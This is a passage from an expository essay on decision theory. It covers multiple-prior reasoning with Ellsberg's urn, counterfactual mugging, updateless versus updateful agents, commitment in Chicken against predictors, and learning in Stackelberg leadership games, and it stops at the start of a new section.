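When an agent works with a set of priors, the plan it makes in advance can also differ from the choice it makes after updating. The standard example is a version of a problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and a bet pays 1 if it covers that ball's colour.

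Suppose an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and most would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single prior fits both preferences, since the first requires black to be less likely than red and the second requires it to be more likely. The worst-case rule fits both. If the agent considers anything from 15 to 45 black balls possible, red wins with 30 balls, while black might win with only 15. "Black or yellow" wins with 60 balls whatever the mixture, while "red or yellow" might win with only 45.

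*Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) adds an announcement before the bet pays out. The agent hears whether the ball is yellow and, if it isn't, may switch between black and red. If the ball is yellow, both bets win.

| | 15 black, 45 yellow | 45 black, 15 yellow | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In advance: black or yellow** | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| **In advance: red or yellow** | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
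| **After "not yellow": black** | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| **After "not yellow": red** | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In advance, the agent prefers to bet on black or yellow. If it then hears "not yellow" and updates each of its priors in the usual way, it prefers red. Before the announcement, the chance of winning with black or yellow was two thirds however many black balls there were, because an urn with fewer black balls has more yellow ones. Once yellow is ruled out, having fewer black balls lowers the chance of winning, so the agent starts to worry about an urn with only 15 of them, which had not troubled it before.

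Switching to red after "not yellow" amounts to betting on "red or yellow" from the start, so the agent's guarantee falls from 2/3 to 1/2. Beforehand, the agent would pay up to 1/6 to prevent itself from switching. Commitment has value here simply because the agent has more than one prior, since there is no predictor or rival and the agent forgets nothing. Switching isn't necessarily a mistake, though. It would raise the chance of winning to 5/6 if the urn held only 15 black balls, and the lower guarantee matters only if the guarantee was the right thing to want.

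### Changing the set of priors

Epstein and Schneider show that the reversal cannot occur if the set of priors is *rectangular*, meaning that any probability the set allows for an announcement can be combined with any probabilities it allows for the outcomes given that announcement. In the urn, the probability of hearing "not yellow" lies between 1/2 and 5/6, and the probability that the ball is then red lies between 0.4 and 2/3. If these ranges combine freely, the lowest probability of "black or yellow" drops to 4/9, while that of "red or yellow" stays at 1/2. The agent therefore prefers to bet on "red or yellow" before the announcement and still prefers red after hearing "not yellow".

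The drawback is serious, because multiplying the two ranges gives red a probability between 0.2 and 0.56, as though the urn held anywhere from 18 to 50 red balls, when the agent knows there are exactly 30. Epstein and Schneider admit that consistency here requires reversing the natural ranking, and conclude that consistency is problematic in some settings. They reply that the set in their model also reflects the agent's reasoning backwards from later choices, so it can contain probabilities that match no urn the agent considers possible. Their approach works better when the uncertainty arises step by step. If a quantity goes up or down by one each day, and the agent knows only that the chance of a rise is between 40 and 60 per cent every time, the set is already rectangular.

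Rectangularity also depends on the order in which information arrives. If the announcement were "red" or "not red", the original set of priors would already be rectangular. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) describes a setting in which no set with more than one prior is rectangular for two different orders of information. Choosing the set for a long mission would therefore require knowing what the mission will find out first. The method also cannot always restore consistency in games where the players have perfect recall. *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (2014) gives a counterexample.

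### Expecting one's own reversal

An agent that can't bind itself can still foresee that it will switch. It then treats "black or yellow" as a bet it won't be able to keep, and plans on a guarantee of 1/2. This avoids surprises, but Good's theorem about free information no longer holds for the agent. It could have kept its guarantee of 2/3 without the announcement, so it would pay not to hear whether the ball is yellow.

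This kind of planning also rules out the choices that Ellsberg described, in which most people bet on red rather than black when a yellow ball pays nothing, but on black when yellow also pays. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, point out that once the agent knows the ball isn't yellow, it faces the same choice between red and black in both problems. An agent that reasons backwards from that choice must therefore pick the same colour in both.

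### Keeping to the original plan

Hanany and Klibanoff prefer an agent that carries out its plan, and they look for ways of updating that allow this. After hearing "not yellow", their agent updates only some of its priors. If yellow would have paid, it might keep only the priors with at least 30 black balls, so it is content to stay with black. If yellow would have paid nothing, it might keep only those with at most 30, so it stays with red.

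An agent that settled on exactly 30 black balls would be consistent in both problems, but settling on a single belief doesn't work in general. In their version of the urn, Hanany and Klibanoff add an option that pays 19/36 whichever of the two remaining colours comes up. An agent that thought the colours equally likely would abandon its plan and take that option. To keep to its plan in both problems, it needs different beliefs in each, although it has seen the same evidence.

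It is strange for an agent's beliefs about an urn to depend on a prize it can no longer win. *Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning and decision for agents with sets of priors, makes the same dependence more explicit. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy (2020) have the agent keep two extra pieces of information for each prior when it updates, namely how probable that prior made the observation and how much the agent expected to gain, under that prior, in the cases the observation has ruled out.

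In the urn, let b be the proportion of black balls, so that the proportion of yellow ones is 2/3 − b. After "not yellow", the agent scores its two options like this:

$$\text{black: } b + \left(\tfrac{2}{3} - b\right) = \tfrac{2}{3}, \qquad \text{red: } \tfrac{1}{3} + \left(\tfrac{2}{3} - b\right) = 1 - b.$$

The term in brackets is what yellow would have paid. Since b may be as high as 1/2, the worst case for red is 1/2, and the agent stays with black. It doesn't need to bind itself, because its way of updating always makes it follow the plan it would have chosen at the start.

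Diffractor and Kosoy extend this method to environments that react to the agent's policy. They replace a predictor with a set of ordinary environments, each containing a fixed guess about the policy. If the agent acts contrary to the guess, it receives an enormous or infinite reward. The worst case is then always an environment with the right guess, so the agent plans as if the prediction will be correct.

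The main argument for using sets of environments is that the world is more complicated than any agent in it, so none of the agent's hypotheses will describe it exactly. A set can describe just one regularity and leave everything else open. If the true environment belongs to the set, the agent can expect at least the worst-case value over that set.

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, turns this into a learning problem in which each arm has an unknown set of distributions, and an adversary picks one from the set in every round. She proves upper bounds on regret for certain classes of such problems, but measures regret against a lower benchmark than usual. If an arm's average reward can be anything from 0.6 to 0.9, an agent that averages 0.6 has no regret. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) acknowledges that competing with the worst-case value is easier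 than competing with the best choice in hindsight. The approach doesn't remove traps either. An ordinary environment is the special case where the set has one member, so the argument about the closed door still applies.

### Whether an agent can lack probabilities

In *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that agents are ever unable to assign at least vague probabilities. He thinks they have to assign them, because every rule for deciding without probabilities is terrible.

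Schwarz's example is a discarded plastic bag in a park. Someone offers you a million pounds, unless the bag contains a red tetrahedron inscribed "R.H.S." in green ink, in which case you owe a penny. If you compare options only by their worst outcomes, you have to refuse. Schwarz supports the general claim with Johan Gustafsson's theorem that no rule for choice under ignorance satisfies five plausible conditions. Two of these are that an option which is never worse and sometimes better must be preferred, and that describing one state of the world as two shouldn't affect the choice.

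Giving every state equal probability violates the last of these conditions, since splitting a state gives it more weight. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, replies that every plausible rule depends on how we divide up the states, and he defends equal probabilities over states divided in a privileged way. Schwarz suspects that this version leads to terrible decisions too. After a thousand black ravens, it might favour betting that the next one isn't black, because there are so many other colours it could be.

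The bag example is a good argument against considering outcomes without assigning them probabilities, but a weak one against the worst-case rule for a set of priors. The deal has a positive expected value unless the tetrahedron is more than 99.999999 per cent likely to be in the bag, so an agent following the rule will accept if its set excludes such priors. Vague probabilities are similar to a set of priors, so the real disagreement is about whether to act on the worst prior in the set.

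If Schwarz is right, the agent at the urn should settle on one prior. If it expects 30 black balls, it is indifferent between red and black both before and after the announcement, so it has no use for a commitment. It also has no reason to prefer "black or yellow", so it would have to regard the choice most people make as a mistake, or at best a matter of taste.

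## When learning weakens a commitment

An agent with a single prior and perfect memory gains nothing from commitment if its environment does not react to its policy. A *predictor* does react, because it forecasts the agent's policy and acts on the forecast. What the agent would do after one observation can then affect what happens to it after a different one. The best policy in advance may therefore require an action that looks clearly bad once the agent has learned which situation it is in, even if its prior was accurate.

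### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example comes from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A predictor called Omega, whose honesty nobody doubts, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $1,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent first hears of the game when the coin has already landed heads, and it will never play again. (Nesov swaps heads and tails and offers $10,000, but with a smaller prize the prior matters more.)

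Paying now costs $100 and brings in nothing. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying was worth

$$0.5 \times 1000 - 0.5 \times 100 = 450$$

dollars, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. An agent that had known about the game would have wanted to bind itself. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if it refuses.

The proof that planning and updating agree splits a policy's value into what it earns after some record h and what it earns everywhere else. If h is heads, switching from paying to refusing raises the first part from −50 to 0. With an ordinary coin, the second part would not change, but Omega reduces it from 500 to 0.

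This can happen even if Omega is imperfect. If its forecasts are right with probability a, someone who would pay gets the prize on tails with probability a, and someone who would refuse gets it with probability 1 − a. Paying is the better policy when 1000(2a − 1) is more than 100, or a is above 0.55.

The prior matters as well. If q is the prior probability of tails, the commitment is worth

$$1000q - 100(1-q) = 1100q - 100,$$

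which is positive only if q is above 1/11. An agent that gives tails a chance of 1 in 20 loses $45 on average by committing, so it should refuse. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) asks where the 0.5 in the usual calculation comes from. In this game Omega supplies it by saying that the coin was fair. Elsewhere the agent has to supply its own figure, and two agents that reason in the same way may end up with opposite policies.

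The agent also needs a view about which predictors exist, since a rival might reward people who would refuse to pay Omega. According to a comment under *Counterfactual Mugging*, if both predictors offer a prize ten times the payment Omega asks for, committing to pay is best only if the chance of meeting the rival instead of Omega is below 9/29.

### Whether to pay

Another comment under Nesov's essay gives a more familiar case. A company sells $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, and only two tickets are left, one of them the winner. You are away, so a neighbour buys one for you, and it loses. It seems right to pay him back even though the money buys you nothing now, but you will go on living next to him and want him to do you such favours again. You will have no future dealings with Omega, so the case is weaker support for paying Omega than it seems.

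A symmetrical version of the game is a better argument for paying. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then hands over $1,000 if it predicts that the agent would also have paid on the other side. An agent that always pays gains $900 for certain. An agent that looks at the coin and then considers only what paying will now bring about always refuses, because the prize depends on what it would have done if the coin had landed the other way, so it gets nothing either way.

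So an agent that ignores what it would have done elsewhere can end up worse off in the actual world. In the original game, however, the agent that pays on heads is $100 poorer, and nothing in the symmetrical version offsets that loss.

### The same game with a digit of pi

The game works without a coin if the agent is logically uncertain. In *Logical Uncertainty*, Bloom and Demski use the googolth digit of pi as an example (a googol is a 1 followed by a hundred zeros). That digit is definitely odd or definitely even, but someone who can't calculate it would naturally give each possibility a probability of 0.5.

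An even digit stands for heads and an odd one for tails. Before anyone does the calculation, committing to pay is again worth $450. Once the agent has calculated that the digit is even, it knows that the $1,000 was never possible, whereas a coin could have landed the other way. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov argues that this difference shouldn't matter. He leans towards paying in both games, though he admits he has changed his mind more than once about whether a human should pay.

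Omega's prediction is harder to define in this version. A program could calculate the digit and pay only if it is odd. If the digit is even, the program keeps its $100. If the digit is odd and Omega runs the program unchanged, Omega sees it pay and hands over the prize, so the program would win either way. Nesov therefore has Omega edit the program first, replacing the result of its calculation with "even". The edited program doesn't pay, so the original gets no prize.

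A comment under Nesov's essay objects that the result now depends on how Omega does the editing. If Omega asked what a program would do if the number 1 were even, there would be no objective answer, because the oddness of 1 affects too much else. But Omega can find out what the program would do if *told* that the digit of pi was even, by running the program on that input. Nesov replied that knowledge about a remote digit of pi is stored in one place in a mind, so Omega can change it and leave nearly everything else alone. That seems right for the googolth digit but not for the number 1, and there is no obvious place to draw the line between such cases.

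*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) concludes that an agent that never wants to change its own way of deciding seems to need a "logical prior" that stays fixed forever. It would then have to keep paying Omega even when the fact in question had become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. But it could hardly treat all its logical conclusions this way, because it needs some of them to work out which policy is best.

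### Updateless, resolute and sophisticated agents

An *updateful* agent chooses at each moment the action that is best by its updated beliefs, so it refuses to pay on heads. An *updateless* agent chooses the policy that is best by its prior and follows it whatever it observes, so it pays. The policy can still depend on observations. In the two-armed bandit, an updateless agent drops arm B after a run of failures, just as an updateful one does, because the best policy includes that instruction.

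It also has to choose the policy as a whole. Suppose an agent sees how a coin has landed and picks $10 or $20, but gets the money only if a simulation of it that saw the other side picks the same amount. If the agent chooses separately for each side and expects its simulated self to pick $10, then $10 is the better choice, so it can end up picking $10 on both sides. If it compares complete policies, it picks $20 on both sides.

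Philosophers had drawn similar distinctions before anyone wrote about Omega. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, McClennen (1990) contrasts *myopic*, *sophisticated* and *resolute* choosers, and finds the distinction between the first two in work by the economist Robert Strotz. Myopic choosers make each decision as it arises. Sophisticated choosers foresee their later choices and make only plans they will carry out, like the agent at Ellsberg's urn that expected its own reversal. Resolute choosers keep to their plan even when they would choose differently if they were starting afresh.

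The outcome of counterfactual mugging depends on when the agent learns about the game and whether it can bind itself. In the first two columns, Omega makes its forecast after the agent has made its plans.

| | Hears before the toss, can bind itself | Hears before the toss, can't bind itself | Hears after heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sophisticated** | Binds itself and pays | Refuses | Refuses |
| **Resolute** | Pays | Pays | Has no earlier plan to keep |
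| **Updateless** | Pays | Pays | Pays |

The sophisticated agent is consistent in the sense that it never abandons a plan. But it would pay up to $450 for a way to bind itself, and if it could choose how it decides before the toss, it would choose a different method.

Unlike an updateless agent, a resolute agent looks back to a plan it made earlier, and it may never have made one. One can extend resolute choice to this case by asking what the agent *would* have resolved if it had thought about the matter. The extended version comes close to updateless choice, though the agent still has to decide which earlier moment to use as the standard.

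McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier defend resolute choice using Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to keep the money. Since you know this, you also know that you will have no reason to drink it when the afternoon comes, and it is hard to intend something you are sure you won't do.

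A resolute agent forms the intention, collects the money and drinks. Gauthier and McClennen think this is rational. They argue that an agent should follow the method of deliberation that best serves its concerns, and that always picking the best available act leaves it without the million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, however, that there is no general agreement that drinking the toxin is rational, and those who find it absurd count that as a reason to reject the theory. Paying Omega is even harder to accept, because the person who drinks the toxin already has a million dollars, while the agent that pays on heads has received nothing and never will.

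### Chicken against a perfect predictor

When the other agent wants something for itself, a policy can pay off without the agent ever having to do the costly part. Take the earlier game of Chicken, and suppose that Bob moves first and Ann sees what he does before she chooses. Bob is a perfect predictor of Ann's policy. Ann has four policies, since each of Bob's two moves can lead her to dare or to yield:

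| Ann's policy | Bob gets, if he yields | Bob gets, if he dares | Bob's choice | Ann gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always yield** | −0.5 | 0 | Dare | −1 |
| **Do the opposite of Bob** | −1 | 0 | Dare | −1 |
| **Do the same as Bob** | −0.5 | −10 | Yield | −0.5 |
| **Always dare** | −1 | −10 | Yield | 0 |

Once Bob has moved, Ann's best response is to do the opposite, and an updateful Ann would do so. Bob knows she will give way if he dares, so he dares and she gets −1. If her policy is to dare whatever he does, he yields, and she gets the best payoff in the game without crashing.

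The first to commit usually has the advantage in Chicken. Here Bob moves first, but he reads Ann's policy before he moves, so in effect she has committed before him. Standard game theory would still reject her policy, because it commonly requires a strategy to be *subgame perfect*, meaning best from every point in the game, including points the players never reach. If Bob did dare, Ann would lose 9 by not yielding. Schelling's threats have the same problem, because whoever makes one would rather not carry it out. Here the predictor's forecast makes the commitment credible, in place of a visible binding.

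### Responding to a fact and being steered by it

An agent's action depends on a fact if the agent would have done something else if the fact had been different. Such dependence is useful. For example, if Ann's action depends on what an oncoming driver does, and that driver is reckless and predicts nothing, she yields and loses 1 instead of 10.

The same dependence lets other agents steer her when they control what she responds to. If Bob foresees that she would yield to a driver who dares, he can make her yield by daring.

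Which effect matters more depends on what Ann believes about Bob. Suppose she thinks he is a perfect predictor with probability r and otherwise dares regardless of what she does. Her expected utility is −10(1 − r) if she always dares and −1 if she does the opposite of Bob, so she should ignore his move only if r is above 0.9.

Ann also has to decide whether to use the information before she knows Bob's move. If she looks first and decides afterwards, her decision will depend on what she saw. If she uses the information when he dares and ignores it when he yields, she is still a driver who yields to anyone who dares, and Bob can predict that. If she resolves to ignore it whatever it shows, she has made the decision without it. So Ann faces a trade-off between responding well and being hard to manipulate, and any way of resolving it rests on her prior.

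An agent can sometimes avoid the trade-off if it knows in advance how it will use a piece of information. Suppose the only use for the googolth digit of pi is to answer a quiz question. The agent can commit to calculating the digit during the quiz and letting it affect nothing else, so it wins the quiz and still pays Omega. But agents can rarely list all the uses of what they might learn, or foresee what else they will come to understand while learning it.

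An agent can commit to ignoring some facts while still responding to others. Ann can ignore Bob's move and still brake for a fallen tree. With three facts there are 2³ = 8 sets of facts an agent could ignore, and with thirty there are more than a billion. These commitments can't all be ranked from weaker to stronger, because an agent that ignores only Bob's move is neither more nor less committed than one that ignores only the tree. An agent can also learn by thinking, without observing anything new. Ann may work out that Bob is likely to dare just by thinking about his incentives, and that possibility can give her a reason to commit before she has thought very much.

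### Whether information can hurt an updateless agent

A defender of updateless choice can object that this misdescribes the agent. An updateless agent never has to avoid information. It learns whatever it can, then reacts as its earlier self would have wanted in that situation. Information harms only agents that respond to it badly, unless someone punishes an agent merely for knowing something, and the punisher would normally lose by doing so.

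The objection is correct about learning. Good's theorem about free information holds for an updateless agent even when it faces a predictor, because the agent can still choose a policy that ignores what it sees. This is true as long as nobody reacts to the mere fact that the agent looked. Under that condition, if Ann is updateless, she can watch Bob all the way down the road without being worse off for it.

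But this doesn't remove the trade-off. Ann still has to decide which observations can affect her actions, and her prior may lead her to decide badly. Suppose Ann and Bob are both updateless, and each starts out 95 per cent sure that the other is a predictor who will give way. By the calculation above, that is enough for each of them to commit to daring. Both are wrong, and they crash despite having all the information they could want about each other's approach, because they had decided in advance not to act on it.

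The defender may reply that intelligent agents would look for an arrangement that is good for both, and would discourage bullies at little loss to themselves. In Chicken, if Bob has committed to daring, Ann can dare with a probability of, say, 0.06. Bob then gets −0.6 on average, which is worse than the −0.5 he would get if both yielded, so he has a reason not to become a bully. Ann gets −1.54 on average, a small loss compared with the −1 she would get by yielding.

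This helps only if Bob has the same idea of a good arrangement. He may think it fairer to toss a coin for who goes first, or he may have settled on a policy of punishing anyone who resists. Whether Ann should expect her policy to persuade him or provoke him again depends on her prior. An optimist may well be right that agents with sensible priors would usually coordinate, but that depends on which priors agents are likely to have and doesn't follow from their being updateless.

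### Updating on calculations but not on observations

One proposed compromise is for the agent to be updateless about what it observes, such as coin flips and other drivers' visible moves, but updateful about what it works out for itself. It would pay Omega when the game uses a coin and refuse when it uses a digit of pi. The argument is that games like the digit of pi are presumably rare, and that an agent that accepts the results of its own thinking won't be stuck with the opinions it had before it started thinking.

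The distinction it draws faces an old philosophical objection. W. V. Quine denied that there is any sharp line between truths that hold by logic or meaning and truths about the world. One practical answer is to count whatever reaches the agent through its sensors as an observation and whatever it computes internally as a calculation. But the agent must then treat the digit differently depending on whether it worked out the digit itself or read it off a pocket calculator.

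The compromise has a worse problem in Chicken. Suppose Ann can't see Bob's move, but she has a copy of his program and can calculate that he will dare. Under the compromise she accepts the result and yields, so a Bob who knows this dares, and she gets −1. If she could instead see his move through her windscreen, she would dare even if he did, so he would yield. Bob would therefore rather show Ann his program than his move. Ann could also gain from being visibly unable to do the calculation, so the compromise still leaves some reason to avoid thinking.

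Supporters of the compromise can accept such losses to keep an otherwise workable theory. They can add that an agent that foresees such a game may bind itself by other means, perhaps by building a second agent that ignores the calculation. This would help with any single game, but the agent would still have to choose the binding before doing the calculation, and so before knowing much about what it was giving up.

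### Problems that remain open

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009, has become less confident in it. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai (2023) writes that he is not sure the theory is on the right track and lists the problems he had been trying to solve before he mostly stopped working on decision theory.

Two of them have already come up. Nobody knows how to make an agent updateless about logic, and the rush to commit first extends to thinking as well as acting. Nobody has settled what it means to ask what would follow if a program returned a different output than it actually does, which is the difficulty with Omega's editing. UDT also assumes that an agent can read its own source code and so reason about how its decisions are correlated with those of others. Humans can't read theirs, and Dai asks how they are supposed to reason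 about these correlations.

Other items on the list concern values. People care more about themselves than about others exactly like them. Such values create conflicts between an agent's earlier and later selves, which UDT avoids only by assuming that the agent has no such values. UDT also treats disputes about what one may infer from one's own existence as differences in preference. Dai doubts whether that is right and asks where those preferences would come from.

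He also says that game theory in general becomes more confusing for updateless agents, and gives an example in which they do worse than their rivals. Three agents know that two of them are updateless and one is an ordinary causal reasoner, which considers only what its own action causes. Two of the three, chosen at random, play a single game in which each can cooperate or defect. The causal reasoner knows that its partner is updateless, but an updateless agent can't tell which kind it has met. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0.

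An updateless agent reasons that it has an even chance of being paired with the other updateless agent, which will decide as it does. Cooperating is then worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 and defecting is worth 1, so it cooperates. The causal reasoner defects and gets 5, since its partner always cooperates. It would see no reason to become updateless, so Dai asks on what basis we can call updateless decision theory (UDT) an advance.

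One commenter under Dai's list replied that this is just an instance of a more general advantage. In the commenter's view, it is always useful for others to believe wrongly that you will act as they do, just as it is useful to be able to cheat when nobody suspects you. That explains the result fairly well, but it also implies that updateless agents are open to this kind of free-riding whenever they can't tell who they are dealing with.

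A second reply, from the infra-Bayesian side, argues that no theory could be best against everyone. Suppose an ideal theory gave one definite result in every game. Two drivers who followed it would have to share the gains of Chicken equally, for instance by tossing a coin. A rock in the road would do better than either of them, because any sensible driver swerves for it. Dai objects that a rock is not a decision theory, so the example doesn't explain why an agent that *has* a theory should want to exchange it for UDT.

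The infra-Bayesian alternative is a form of haggling. Each agent starts by demanding its best possible payoff and gradually lowers its demand, until some group of agents can guarantee its members what they ask. If all three agents in Dai's example haggle the same way, they cooperate. If one lowers its demands much more slowly, it may go on defecting while the other two cooperate. If all three haggle very differently, they may all defect. The result again depends on the agents' priors, and the reply describes the choice of prior as partly subjective, which Dai finds unsatisfying. The work was unpublished at the time, and an initial claim that haggling always leads to an outcome where no agent could do better without another doing worse was withdrawn.

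### The case for updating on everything

A fully updateful agent, which keeps its $100 once the coin has landed heads, avoids most of these problems. It doesn't have to decide what it would have done if a digit of pi had been different, or which moment's prior to treat as authoritative.

Updating also helps protect an agent from its own mistaken prior beliefs. Suppose Ann sees clear evidence that Bob is a reckless driver who predicts nothing. An updateful Ann yields. An updateless Ann may have decided in advance that such evidence would usually come from a predictor who was bluffing, and that she should therefore dare whatever she learned about him. If she was wrong about that, she will crash, because no evidence about Bob can change her decision.

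The updateful agent also has limited losses in Chicken, since it never gets less than −1. This matters if a crash is fatal. Suppose 95 per cent of drivers are predictors who yield to anyone committed to daring, and the rest always dare. A committed driver averages −0.5 per meeting, which is better than the updateful driver's −1, but its chance of surviving 50 meetings is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. If committed and updateful drivers started in equal numbers, about 93 per cent of those left after 50 meetings would be updateful. Similarly, gamblers who stake everything on each favourable bet have the highest average winnings, but nearly all of them go broke.

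In another version of the story, the updateful drivers die out. Every predictor they meet takes advantage of them, and if they lose money or territory each time, they may have nothing left after 50 meetings. It isn't clear which effect would be stronger outside a made-up example.

An updateful agent can still make commitments. If it hears of Omega's game before the toss, it can sign Nesov's contract and collect the expected $450. An updateful Ann can throw her steering wheel out of the window if Bob hasn't moved yet. Updateful agents lose when a predictor made its forecast before they knew about it, or when they have no way to bind themselves.

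## Committing without knowing who the other agents are

Ann's commitment to daring works if Bob predicts it and gives way. But reckless drivers never give way. Suppose Bob is reckless with probability p and otherwise an ordinary predictor, and that Ann has thought of both types. As before, committing to daring is worth −10p and yielding to anyone who dares is worth −1, so committing is better only if p is below 1/10.

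If Ann could learn Bob's type first, she would commit against the ordinary Bob and yield to the reckless one, and her average payoff would be −p.

| Chance that Bob is reckless | Commit to daring | Yield if he dares | Learn his type first | Value of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.02** | −0.2 | −1 | −0.02 | 0.18 |
| **0.1** | −1 | −1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| **0.5** | −5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Knowing Bob's type is worth most at p = 0.1, where the two policies are equally good. But Ann gains the full 0.9 only if an ordinary Bob can't pass for a reckless one. Suppose she judges drivers by how wildly they weave on the approach. An ordinary Bob gets −1 if she recognises him and 0 if she takes him for reckless, so he would give up as much as 1 in payoff to be able to weave convincingly. If a fraction m of ordinary drivers can do this, knowing how a driver weaves is worth 0.9(1 − m) to Ann, which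 falls to zero when all of them can.

### Threatening with a small probability

Ann can do better without learning Bob's type. Suppose Bob moves first, and Ann commits to daring if he yields and to daring with probability 0.11 if he dares. An ordinary Bob who can predict her policy, but not the random outcome, expects −1.1 from daring and −1 from yielding, so he yields. Against a reckless Bob, she loses 0.11 × 10 + 0.89 × 1 = 1.99 on average, instead of the 10 she would lose by always daring. If Bob is reckless with probability p, her policy is worth −1.99p, which is better than always yielding to a driver who dares as long as p is below about 0.5. At p = 0.1 it is worth about −0.2, and learning Bob's type would add only 0.1.

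But the figure of 0.11 depends on Bob's payoffs. If a crash costs him 5 instead of 10, he expects to lose only 0.55 by daring, so he dares. Ann then gets −1.99 whichever type she meets, which is worse than yielding. Committing to dare with certainty would still have made the ordinary Bob yield. The milder threat is safer against reckless drivers, but it requires Ann to know more about ordinary ones.

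### Leadership games

Ann's problem is a *leadership game*, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it and chooses his best reply. Economists also call it a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who published a model of competing firms in 1934. The following example is from *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, 2009). The leader chooses the row, and her payoff comes first.

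| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both players choose at once, the leader plays Up, which is better for her whatever the follower does. The follower's best response is Left, so the leader gets 2. If she commits to Down, he plays Right and she gets 3. If she commits to tossing a fair coin between Up and Down, the follower is indifferent between Left and Right. If he settles ties in her favour, he plays Right and she gets 3.5 on average. (A slightly higher chance of Down would make him prefer Right.) *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that a leader who can commit to randomising always does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the game without commitment.

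That guarantee assumes that she knows how the follower will reply. Suppose that with probability q he is a type who always plays Left. The coin toss then earns her 1.5 against that type and 3.5 − 2q on average, while Up earns 2 against either type. If q is above 3/4, she should commit to Up instead.

Police at Los Angeles airport used an algorithm based on these games to place checkpoints at random on the roads leading in and to choose patrol routes for their dogs. But the approach requires knowing the attacker's utility function, which *Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2015) calls arguably its most severe limitation. In practice, estimates of this function come from risk experts and historical data, and are usually very uncertain.

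A leader may know every type she might face and the payoffs of each, but not how likely each type is. She could then look for the commitment with the best worst case. Letchford and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can even approximate this commitment in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. So a leader may be logically uncertain about what to commit to even when she has a complete list of possible opponents.

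### Learning by trial

If the game repeats, the leader can experiment. In the example above, the follower switches from Right to Left when the chance of Up passes 1/2. A leader who doesn't know this can try one probability, see how the follower replies, and halve the range in which the switch must lie. After ten rounds she knows the switching point to within about a thousandth. Letchford and colleagues extend this method to games with more actions, assuming that every reply that matters is the best one for a reasonably large share of the leader's possible strategies. Without such an assumption, learning can be very slow. *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (2024) cites a proof that the number of trials can grow exponentially when both players have many actions.

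The task is much easier if the leader knows the follower's possible types. If there are six, for example, and the follower's type never changes, she needs only six rounds. In each round she plays the commitment that would be best against a different type, and afterwards she keeps whichever earned her the most.

Balcan and colleagues give an algorithm for a defender who faces a new attacker in every round. An adversary chooses the sequence of attackers in advance from a known list of types. The algorithm's average loss per round, compared with the best single commitment in hindsight, goes to zero, even if the defender sees only which target each attacker chose.

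They also prove that this is impossible if attackers can be of any type. In their proof, a defender has one patrol and three targets, and loses 1 whenever someone attacks the first or third target. She guards the first with probability p and the third otherwise. Each attacker chooses the harmless second target if p lies in a certain interval, and one of the other two if it doesn't. The first attacker's interval is the lower or upper half of the range from 0 to 1, and each later attacker's interval is one half of the previous attacker's. A coin toss picks the half each time, so the defender can't predict the next interval from past attackers. She guesses wrong half the time and loses T/2 on average over T rounds. Yet some value of p lies in every interval, and a defender who had committed to it from the start would have lost nothing. After twenty rounds, such values fill less than a millionth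 of the range, so she would have been very unlikely to pick one by chance.

### Followers who mislead the leader

Letchford and colleagues assume either that a new follower arrives in each round or that the follower cares only about the current round. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* that a follower who expects to meet the leader again may accept a worse result now to mislead her.

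In the game with the coin toss, the follower averages 0.5 if the leader learns his true payoffs. Suppose that during her trials he acts as if he prefers Right only when she plays Down at least 90 per cent of the time. Given the payoffs he appears to have, her best commitment is to play Down 90 per cent of the time, which earns her 3.1 and him 0.9. She still earns more than she would without a commitment, so she has no reason to suspect anything from her results.

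*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that in several versions of this problem, a follower can always compute the best payoffs to pretend to have, or nearly the best. According to *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023), the follower doesn't need to know the leader's payoffs beforehand if he can test which commitments a given pretence would lead the leader to make.

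Learning by trial also requires commitments that expire after each round. Ann can't throw her steering wheel out of the window, see what Bob does, and then try a different commitment in the same meeting. The builders of a probe whose software is fixed at launch have only one attempt. Letchford and colleagues admit that even in repeated games, losses during the learning phase may be too high for security work, though they may be bearable in electronic commerce.

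### Commitments that the follower sees imperfectly

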